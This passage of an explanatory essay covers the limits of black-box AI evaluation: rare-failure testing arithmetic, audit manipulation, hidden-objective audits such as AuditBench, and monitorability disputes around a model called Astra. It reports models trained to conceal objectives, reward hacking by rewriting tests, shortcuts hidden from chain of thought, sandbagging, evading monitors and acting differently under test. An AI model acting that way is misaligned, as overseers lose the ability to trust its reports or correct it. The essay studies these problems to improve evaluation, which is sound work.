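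Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model to predict its success on individual questions, using only the 18 ratings and the measure of guessability. They compared the program's predictions with those of two programs that worked from the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used a standard method for turning words into numbers.

The table gives each program's average AUROC. This is the probability that the program predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen question that a model got right than for one that the same model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

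| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text of the question, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Text of the question, turned into numbers | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they held up better on benchmarks the program had not seen. The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Microsoft's summary gives an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but this figure may be AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were right. On familiar tasks, AUROC was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B.

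The results are impressive for a method that uses only outputs, and they show that a model's successes follow a pattern that carries over, to a useful extent, from one kind of question to another. But the predictions became less reliable the further the questions were from the tested range, especially for the reasoning models. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the whole set correctly. The much stronger models of late 2026 would need even harder questions, and the researchers propose extending the scales beyond 5 to cover such questions.

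Information about training could improve the rating of how unusual a question is. The researchers included this rating because a model may have memorised a common question. GPT-4o rated each question by how likely it was to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. Only the developer can check how often a question appeared in a particular model's training data.

An ability profile also describes typical performance. By definition, a model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the questions at that level. Someone deciding whether a system is safe may care about a failure that occurs once in thousands of uses, and none of the curves would reveal it.

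### How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction e of the inputs that a tester might choose, and the tester picks m inputs at random. By the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts at a problem, the probability that all m tests miss the failure is

(1 − e)ᵐ

If a system fails on one in 10,000 inputs, the probability that 1,000 tests all miss the failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 tests has therefore learned very little about whether the system has such a failure.

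To find the failure with probability 1 − h, the tester needs enough tests to bring (1 − e)ᵐ down to h. Taking logarithms gives m = ln(1/h) / −ln(1 − e). When e is small, −ln(1 − e) is almost equal to e, so the number of tests is about

m ≈ ln(1/h) / e

For a 95% chance of detecting a failure, h is 0.05 and ln(1/h) is almost exactly 3. The tester therefore needs about three times as many tests as the number of inputs in which one failure would be expected, or about 30,000 tests for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs.

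| How often the system fails | Chance that 1,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed to find it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 inputs | 0.004% | About 300 |
| Once in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| Once in a million | 99.9% | About 3 million |

If a system passes m tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/m, or about 0.3% after a thousand tests. That may be good enough for a system that suggests recipes. But a thousand tests can't rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, which would mean a thousand failures a day for a service that answers ten million questions daily.

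Average performance is much easier to measure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that about 2,050 random tests are enough to estimate any success rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. This holds for a loan model or a language model of any size. However, those tests can still miss a failure that would make the system unacceptable.

The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only half of the faults in the code a system writes, the rate of visible failures is e/2 and the number of tests needed doubles. An insecure program can look fine and run correctly, so this may be a serious problem in practice.

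Testers can do much better than random sampling when they know what to look for. Someone who suspects that a model gives bad advice about a medicine can ask about it a hundred times. But the arithmetic of random sampling still applies to failures nobody has thought of.

### When a failure is more common in use than in testing

So far, the calculation has assumed that test inputs resemble the inputs people will use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers what happens when they don't. One example is a self-driving car tested on a set of trips that includes very little snow, while a customer in a snowy region may drive in snow on nearly every trip. In another, evaluators test a language model with few hostile messages, but some of its users write mostly in hostile language.

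Srivastava proves a lower limit on how wrong an evaluator's estimate of the risk can be. Suppose snow occurs in a fraction e of the tests and a fraction d of real trips. Let L be the difference between the risk in snow and the risk in other weather, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then no way of estimating the risk from m random tests can guarantee an average error below

(dL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ

The argument compares two cars that behave identically except in snow, where only one is dangerous. If none of the m tests includes snow, the evaluator sees the same results from both cars and must give both the same risk estimate. But their real risks differ by dL, so the estimate must be wrong by at least dL/2 for one of them. The tests miss the snow with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. This argument would give a 2 in the formula where Srivastava has a 4, because one step in his proof is a little looser.

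Suppose it snows on one test trip in 10,000 but on all of a customer's trips, and the dangerous car makes a serious mistake on 40% of snowy trips and hardly any others. After 1,000 tests, the formula gives 0.4/4 × 0.905, or about 0.09, so even the best estimation method can be off by an average of nine percentage points for one of the two cars. An evaluator who had seen 1,000 good trips would probably report a risk near zero, which would be 40 points too low for this customer if the car were the dangerous one. With 30,000 tests, the formula's limit falls to half a point.

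A few dozen trips in snow would expose the problem, so a sensible evaluator would run those rather than 30,000 more in the same mixture of weather. Srivastava's result assumes that the evaluator has no access to the conditions of actual use, but people who test cars know that some driving happens in snow. With a new general-purpose model, evaluators may not know which conditions would expose a similar problem. The developer's records of how people use the system could help identify them.

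An evaluator could also choose each test based on the answers to earlier ones. Srivastava shows that this does not help in the worst case, where the evaluator can detect no pattern in the failing inputs. However the evaluator chooses, the chance of finding a failure in m tests is then at most m × e, where e is the fraction of inputs that fail. For 1,000 tests and a failure that affects one input in 10,000, the chance is at most 10%, about the same as with random testing.

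### Why generality makes testing harder

If a tester could sample at random from the inputs people will really use, 30,000 tests would be as informative about a chatbot as about a loan model, because none of the formulas above depends on the number of possible inputs. A general-purpose model such as a chatbot accepts far more inputs than a loan model. Even if its vocabulary were only 10,000 words, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, though most would be nonsense.

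But nobody can draw such a sample before release. A bank knows roughly who applies for its loans, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it. Tests of such a model are therefore more likely to leave out conditions that matter, as in the example of the car and the snow.

A tester may also have to examine each use separately, because good results in one are weak evidence about rare failures in another. Detecting a failure that occurs once in 1,000 inputs takes about 3,000 tests, which is manageable for a system with one use. A system with 200 uses would need 600,000 tests, and someone would have to judge the results in fields from tax law to plumbing.

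Flexible models cause a further problem, because one answer may reveal little about the next. By contrast, suppose a lender approves everybody above a certain income, and an auditor knows the form of this rule but not the cut-off. If there are 1,000 possible incomes, the auditor can find the cut-off with ten well-chosen queries, because each one halves the remaining range, and will then know every decision the lender would make.

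Now suppose that the model could follow any rule. There are two groups of 1,000 possible applicants, and the auditor tests 100 from each. The model approves 50 in each group, which looks fair. The company could then switch to a model that gives the same 200 answers but approves all the untested applicants in one group and none in the other. The overall approval rates would be 95% and 5%, and the auditor could repeat all 200 queries without noticing the change.

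Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analysed this situation. They asked how far the difference between the groups' approval rates could vary among all the models that agree with the auditor's results. For completely flexible models, the width of that range is

2 − (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the fractions of each group that the auditor has tested. In the loan example, both are 0.1 and the width is 1.8, since the difference could be anything from 90 points in favour of one group to 90 points in favour of the other. The formula depends only on how many applicants the auditor tests in each group. Godinot and colleagues concluded that no method of choosing applicants gives better protection against such a switch than picking the same numbers at random.

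They also point out that an auditor who doesn't know what kind of model a company uses is in the same position as one who faces a completely flexible model, because neither can rule out any pattern of answers. An auditor therefore needs to know the kind of model to do better than random testing, though knowing it may not be enough. Here, information about how a system was built could, in principle, make testing more efficient.

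To see whether this matters for real models, Godinot and colleagues trained four types of classifier on data on students, criminal defendants and people's incomes. They measured each classifier's flexibility by how well it could fit random labels, then simulated random audits of 10% of the records. The more flexible classifiers left more room for manipulation, and on the student and income data the most flexible came close to the theoretical maximum. The effect was much weaker on the defendant data, where none of the classifiers could fit random labels well.

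The experiments used small models that made yes-or-no decisions, so they do not directly measure how hard it is to audit a language model. A language model is far more flexible in this technical sense, which suggests that the problem would be at least as bad. The theorem also concerns a company that may change its model after the audit. If the model stays the same, a large enough random audit will accurately estimate the gap between the groups. But companies often update their models, and an update can make an old audit unreliable even if nobody intends to deceive the auditor.

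### Whether real models resemble the worst case

One objection to the proofs is that nobody trains a model by picking at random from all possible rules. Srivastava acknowledges this limitation, writing that the bounds "do not imply typical trained models" behave in the way he describes. The proofs establish what testing cannot guarantee, but not how often testers miss something important in practice.

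Zhou and colleagues' results support this reply. They used 19 numbers to predict a model's success on a new benchmark with an AUROC of 0.75, which would not be possible if the model's answers were unrelated to one another. However, their evidence concerns common successes and failures on test questions, and rare failures may be harder to predict.

Whether the bounds apply to a particular system depends largely on what one can assume about its training. One helpful assumption is that training made the model behave similarly on similar inputs, so a car that is dangerous in snow would also drive somewhat worse in sleet or heavy rain. If these milder problems appeared on one test trip in 100, about 300 trips would probably reveal them, compared with 30,000 for snow alone. Srivastava's proof rules out such warnings by assuming that the safe and unsafe models behave identically in all other conditions.

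Knowing that the training data covered the conditions of use would also help. A developer who had trained the car on thousands of snowy trips would have good reason to expect a small value of L, the extra risk in snow, and the lower bound shrinks in proportion to L. Coverage makes a large hidden difference less likely, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the model may have learned the wrong lesson from those trips.

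A third assumption is that training did not teach the model to behave differently on a few special inputs. Someone could teach it to do so deliberately by tampering with the training data. It might also happen by accident, for example if the developer rewarded good behaviour only in situations that resembled the tests. Consistent behaviour on other inputs would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves on the special ones.

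All three assumptions are about how the developer made the model. Black-box tests can make the first more plausible, because a tester can check whether small changes to an input produce small changes in the output. They are much less useful for ruling out a deliberate exception, because a model with one would behave normally on all other inputs. If an evaluator accepts the assumptions because the developer says they hold, the assessment again depends on trusting the developer.

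For an ordinary consumer product, it is usually reasonable to assume that failures will give some warning, and to fix the rare ones as users report them. This is much harder to defend when a single failure could be catastrophic or someone has a motive to hide one. In those cases, the worst-case results are a good reason to demand more than a set of passed tests.

### When success is hard to check

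The arithmetic assumes that tests are easy to run and give clear results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has found both conditions increasingly hard to meet. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This requires tasks that people have also attempted, including some too long for the model. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

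In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, evaluators learn only that its limit is higher. They then need longer tasks, and skilled people may have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the November update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer.

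Longer tasks also tend to be harder to score. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a researcher has chosen a promising question. Newsroom America reports that METR also included tasks that require judgement, including one in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to the article, the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

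Results are likely to be uneven because reinforcement learning has worked best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often score the attempts. Automatic scoring also makes these fields convenient for evaluators. Tests made up mostly of checkable tasks will therefore tend to favour what developers can most easily train, and may overestimate the model's ability elsewhere. Kapoor, who had argued alongside Narayanan that safety depends on context, welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests but said much more work was needed.

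Human scoring also makes searching for rare failures very expensive. If an expert needs an hour to judge each result, 30,000 tests would take about 15 years of full-time work. Evaluators can use another AI model as the judge, but they have to find out how often it misses mistakes, and the more it misses, the more tests they need.

Srivastava notes that some models can tell when someone is testing them. Such a model could behave safely in every test and differently in use, so running more tests may not help.

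## Does information about training help evaluators find what testing misses?

An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests needs another kind of evidence, which could come from the model's weights or the developer's records. Casper and colleagues argue that both allow much closer scrutiny than queries alone.

### What each kind of access makes possible

An evaluator who has the weights can search for failures methodically, by calculating how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output and moving step by step towards an input that makes the system fail. People have used such methods to find strings of apparent gibberish that defeat a language model's safeguards and that nobody would be likely to guess. Casper and colleagues concede, however, that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well.

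The weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluator who can only ask questions might compare the answers a model gives to conservatives and liberals, but a finite set of similar answers is weak evidence that the model isn't sycophantic. An evaluator with the weights could train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

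Developers try to train harmful abilities out of a model, but further training on a few examples can bring them back. An evaluator who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to find out how easily this happens.

Information about a model's development helps evaluators work out how a fault got into it. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Someone who only queried a model trained on this material might see a harmful output, but would not learn which data to remove. Access to the data also helps evaluators look for examples that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave on a few specific inputs.

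Evaluators can also use development information to decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers all came from one narrow group, an evaluator knows which biases to look for. If the developer has already tested something thoroughly, the evaluator can test something else. Suppose a failure occurs on one in 10,000 inputs, and an evaluator can use the developer's records to narrow the search to the 1% of inputs where it occurs. About 300 random tests within that 1% will probably find it, compared with about 30,000 across all inputs.

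Safeguards are hard to judge from outside because different ones can produce the same behaviour. Two chatbots might both refuse to explain how to make a poison, one because its developer trained the model to refuse and the other because a separate filter blocks the question. The filter is useless if someone steals the weights and runs the model without it. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access can't study such a filter separately from the model. They also recommend giving auditors the safety training data and the weights from before and after that training, so that auditors can see what it changed.

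Deployment records help evaluators study a system's effects on society, since a model's answers don't show how many people rely on it for medical advice.

Casper and colleagues make a good case that some kinds of evaluation are impossible without information about training. But their paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much more often a well-informed auditor finds a fault. They dispute a claim Google made in 2021, while lobbying over a European law, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about performance, since nobody needs source code to find out how well a program plays chess. It is harder to judge whether access helps auditors find a fault that a model conceals. To settle that, researchers would need to hide a fault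 in a model, give some auditors more access than others, and compare how often they find it.

### A model with a concealed aim

Anthropic ran such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Developers train AI graders, called reward models, to imitate human ratings, and then use them in reinforcement learning. These graders can have quirks, such as giving a recipe a higher mark if it includes chocolate. The researchers wanted a language model that would aim to exploit such quirks whenever it could, whether or not this helped the user, and that would not admit to doing so.

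The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that presented a long list of quirks as research findings. They then trained it to exploit most of those quirks, and finally to keep its aim secret when questioned. The model also began to exploit quirks that the researchers had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had acquired something like a general aim of pleasing its graders rather than a set of separate habits.

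Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it to have that aim. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the aim.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts meant to expose hidden behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. An auditor can see which features are active while the model answers a question and look for any that seem out of place.

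The result is what Casper and colleagues would have predicted, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The teams may also have differed in skill.

The experiment can't show whether the data or the weights mattered more, because every team had both or neither. Separating their effects would take at least two more groups, one with only the weights and one with only the data, preferably with several teams in each.

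The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the quirks in plain English. A team that found these documents could identify the quirks largely by reading them. A real developer's data would seldom describe the model's fault, which might come from thousands of slightly careless ratings, or from a mistake in the grading program that doesn't show up in the data at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence that auditors should have access to training data than that they will usually find the problem in it.

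### Automated audits

Human audits are slow, so researchers have begun to use AI agents, which can repeat an audit hundreds of times. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained each behaviour into some models with sample conversations that demonstrated it, and into others with 40,000 invented documents describing the model as having it.

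Many of the models readily confessed when asked, which a model that was really hiding something might not do. The researchers therefore trained them further not to confess, again in two ways: one used only examples of discreet answers, and the other also penalised confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

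| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| The ability to make the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| The ability to choose the first words of the model's reply, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three abilities, without the second AI model | 34.5–35.0% |
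| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A white-box tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools only change how the auditor puts text into the model and gets text out. In text completion, for example, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a document to continue instead of a question to answer. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal more of it when writing something else. Marks and colleagues had already used text completion, and they also introduced the technique in which the model writes the user's message.

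White-box tools helped less. On models trained on documents and shown only examples of discreet answers, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on demonstrations, they made almost no difference. Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor ignored, couldn't tell from noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools, and the ranking of the tools could change.

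These results narrow the gap between auditors who have a model's weights and those who can only query it. The team that could only query Anthropic's model failed, whereas an automated auditor with the right black-box tools succeeded more than half the time. But the tools that helped most require more control than a chat window provides. Using only ordinary chat, the auditor failed almost two-thirds of its attempts. The scoring was also generous, because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right.

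*AuditBench* shows that the method of training strongly affects how well an audit works. The best auditing tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents. Its advantage was modest on models that had learned from demonstrations, and it largely disappeared when the researchers had also penalised those models for confessing. None of the tools gave the auditor the training data, so the paper can't show how much the data would have added.

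How a model was trained affects what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose half of all suspicious models have a hidden behaviour and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 85% of hidden behaviours, a model that passes has about a 13% chance of hiding one. If it finds only a third, roughly the rate for white-box tools on models trained on demonstrations, the chance is 40%. The clean result looks the same in both cases, so the auditor would need to know something about the training to tell which figure applied.

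In Anthropic's experiment, Marks and colleagues' model had learned about the quirks from invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained this way are easier to audit, so the three successful teams might have had more trouble with a model that had learned the same aim from examples of behaviour.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that handle medical questions and had an AI auditor look for them. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the black-box audit succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. Auditors who can only query a model therefore depend heavily on what it writes. Much of what current models write is their chain of thought, and how far an auditor can trust it depends on how the developer trained the model.

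### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to get a high score without doing the task. For example, it might rewrite the tests its program is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models often discuss such shortcuts openly in their chain of thought, so developers use other AI models to read that text and flag the shortcuts.

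If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.8. A shortcut that the model mentions is then worth only 0.2 points, less than an honest attempt. A shortcut that it doesn't mention is still worth the full point, so training will favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

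Google found signs of this in one of its own training runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

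Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them. It would have mentioned about 89 and not mentioned 11. In an equally long period at the end, it would have taken 126, mentioning about 80 and not mentioning 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. The much larger fall in telltale words may mean that the model also became vaguer about the shortcuts it did mention.

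Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning text would have thought it was becoming more honest. Knowing about the penalty gives evaluators a good reason to stop treating a clean chain of thought as reassuring, though they still wouldn't know how many shortcuts the model took. They would then have to look for shortcuts in the finished work, where Google found that they had increased. Shortcuts are harder to find there, particularly in long tasks, which is why developers started reading the reasoning.

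In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect might differ in a large run. Dragan and Popa used the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

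Even a promise not to penalise the reasoning text may not be enough. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks that allowed shortcuts. In some runs, they included a common precaution called a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Training then maximises roughly

reward − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

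where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained would write the text y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in this formula refers to shortcuts. Yet with the penalty, the models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning claimed that they were solving the problem properly.

One possible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written out a plan to cheat. Such a plan has a low π₀, so training would favour an ordinary-looking explanation with a higher one. If so, a developer could truthfully say that nobody had penalised the model for discussing shortcuts, and its reasoning text could still be misleading. An evaluator would need both a fairly detailed description of the training and knowledge of this experiment to suspect a problem.

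Researchers are developing better ways to trace such effects to their causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the method works on large models, a developer could find out during training that a penalty was teaching the model to stay silent. But measuring these pressures requires access to the training run.

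Outsiders can do something similar with finished models, though less directly. In a short project on GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, Gerson and Aditya studied why models cheat at noughts and crosses and at chess. They could use only the companies' public interfaces, so they sampled the models' behaviour repeatedly to see how a particular action affected what happened next. This method can show which of a model's steps led to the cheating, but not what in its training made those steps likely.

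### The dispute over Astra

A network's design can also affect how much its reasoning text reveals. This became a public issue on 1 September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra model used a technique called "recurrent depth". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch article, describes the reaction.

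A language model chooses each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. A model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write something, so a calculation that needs 1,000 steps in a row must pass through the written text at least nine times. That text may be unclear or misleading, but it has to carry the information the calculation needs, and a monitor can examine it.

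With recurrent depth, the model sends the numbers through some or all of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. Going through 100 layers twice allows 200 steps in a row, and going through them ten times allows 1,000, so the model could complete the whole calculation without writing anything down. Whether recurrent depth matters for safety therefore depends largely on how many times the model repeats its layers, which nobody can tell from its answers.

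The critics were mainly worried about where this could lead. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said he was "extremely concerned" but did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He feared that OpenAI could now greatly increase the number of repetitions. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thought the natural next step was a model whose reasoning was almost entirely hidden. Mowshowitz called the technique "playing with fire" and suggested that laws might be needed to stop companies from competing this way.

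OpenAI disputed The Information's report. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company said Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stated that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra can take at most about twice as many unwritten steps in a row as GPT-4, a model from 2023. That is far too few for Astra to do all its reasoning without writing it out, but it is compatible with some use of recurrent depth, or simply with more layers.

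Pachocki's statement shows how useful a single fact about a model's construction can be. It addresses the critics' worst fear about Astra more directly than any number of sample answers could. But outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't limit what OpenAI might do in its next model.

Two days after the report, OpenAI released Astra and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not mention recurrent depth, but it reports that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without a monitor catching it. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

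Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thought the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument about depth, since a model has to write less for a task with fewer steps.

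The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card that OpenAI published with the model. The card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning, with scores significantly below Sol's at most output lengths. This suggests that writing less doesn't fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging on its own, but the finding about monitoring makes it harder to interpret, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and what share of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, Sol would get 80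 flags. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 40%.

The second possibility is probably too pessimistic. OpenAI's monitors have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and Astra also did better in separate tests of whether it stayed within security boundaries. But some of Astra's improvement could come from a less revealing chain of thought, as the apparent improvement in Google's training run did. To find out how much, someone would have to check a sample of the tasks for misbehaviour without relying on the reasoning text.

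The two sides still disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the decline in monitorability was a by-product of greater intelligence rather than of "architecture changes". This is plausible, because a more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it out. Greater control over the chain of thought is also not unique to Astra. Cheng pointed out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of such control than the models available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

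An evaluator who only wants to know how far to trust Astra's reasoning today can use OpenAI's test results without knowing the cause. Knowing the cause would help predict what comes next. If recurrent depth is responsible, OpenAI could use less of it and other companies could avoid it. If intelligence is responsible, every company's models will become harder to monitor as they improve. Pachocki told reporters he expected monitoring to keep getting harder. A penalty that accidentally reached the reasoning text, like Google's, would be a third possible cause and probably the easiest to fix.

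OpenAI has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without recurrent depth, which could help settle the question. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki was among the researchers who asked developers, in a 2025 paper, to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. OpenAI did report that Astra had become harder to monitor, and concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI also promises not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit", but it doesn't define the limit, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether a later model has crossed it.

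## Is knowing how a system was built enough to predict what it will do?

OpenAI has every record of how it trained Astra, yet its staff had to run tests to find out how well they could monitor the model. Developers choose the data, the method and the amount of computation, but they normally learn most of what a model can do by trying it out. Outsiders with the same records would still have to test the model.

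### What the recipe leaves open

A training recipe consists mainly of data, an objective and a rule for changing the weights. In pretraining, the objective is to reduce the loss. To calculate the loss, the computer takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results over the text. Each training step then changes the weights θ by

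θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η is the size of the step. Nothing in this rule refers to arithmetic, chemistry or honesty. If a model learns to multiply, it does so because multiplying helped it predict text that contained sums.

A network can often reduce its loss in more than one way. If it repeatedly sees "17 × 24 = 408" in training, it could store the answer or develop a procedure for multiplication. Both give the same loss on that line, but only the procedure works for 18 × 23. Which one the network learns may depend on its size, how often each problem recurs and the order of the examples. For a large model, nobody can work this out from the training recipe. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls AI "grown more than designed" for this reason.

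### Forecasting the loss and forecasting a task

The loss itself is fairly predictable. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve known as a scaling law, and extend it to larger ones. A common form is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where p is the number of weights, d is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other constants come from the fit. If a is 0.3, for example, doubling the number of weights shrinks the middle term by about 19%.

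Fitting an accurate scaling law takes many training runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on a model with 268 million. They could not see a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

Performance on a particular task is harder to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no clear trend, or got worse as the loss improved. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

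The difference arises partly because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose chemistry makes up 1% of the tokens, and a model's loss on chemistry falls from 3 to 2. The probability it typically assigns to the right token rises from about 5% to 14%, which could matter a lot to a chemist. But the overall loss falls by only 0.01, and a small improvement on everything else would lower it by the same amount.

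Many tasks also require several correct steps in a row. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves about 3% of the problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. A model that improves steadily at each step can therefore seem to improve suddenly at the whole task.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Working at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion weights and predicted benchmark accuracy directly from training computation, using

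−log Q = A/Cᵅ

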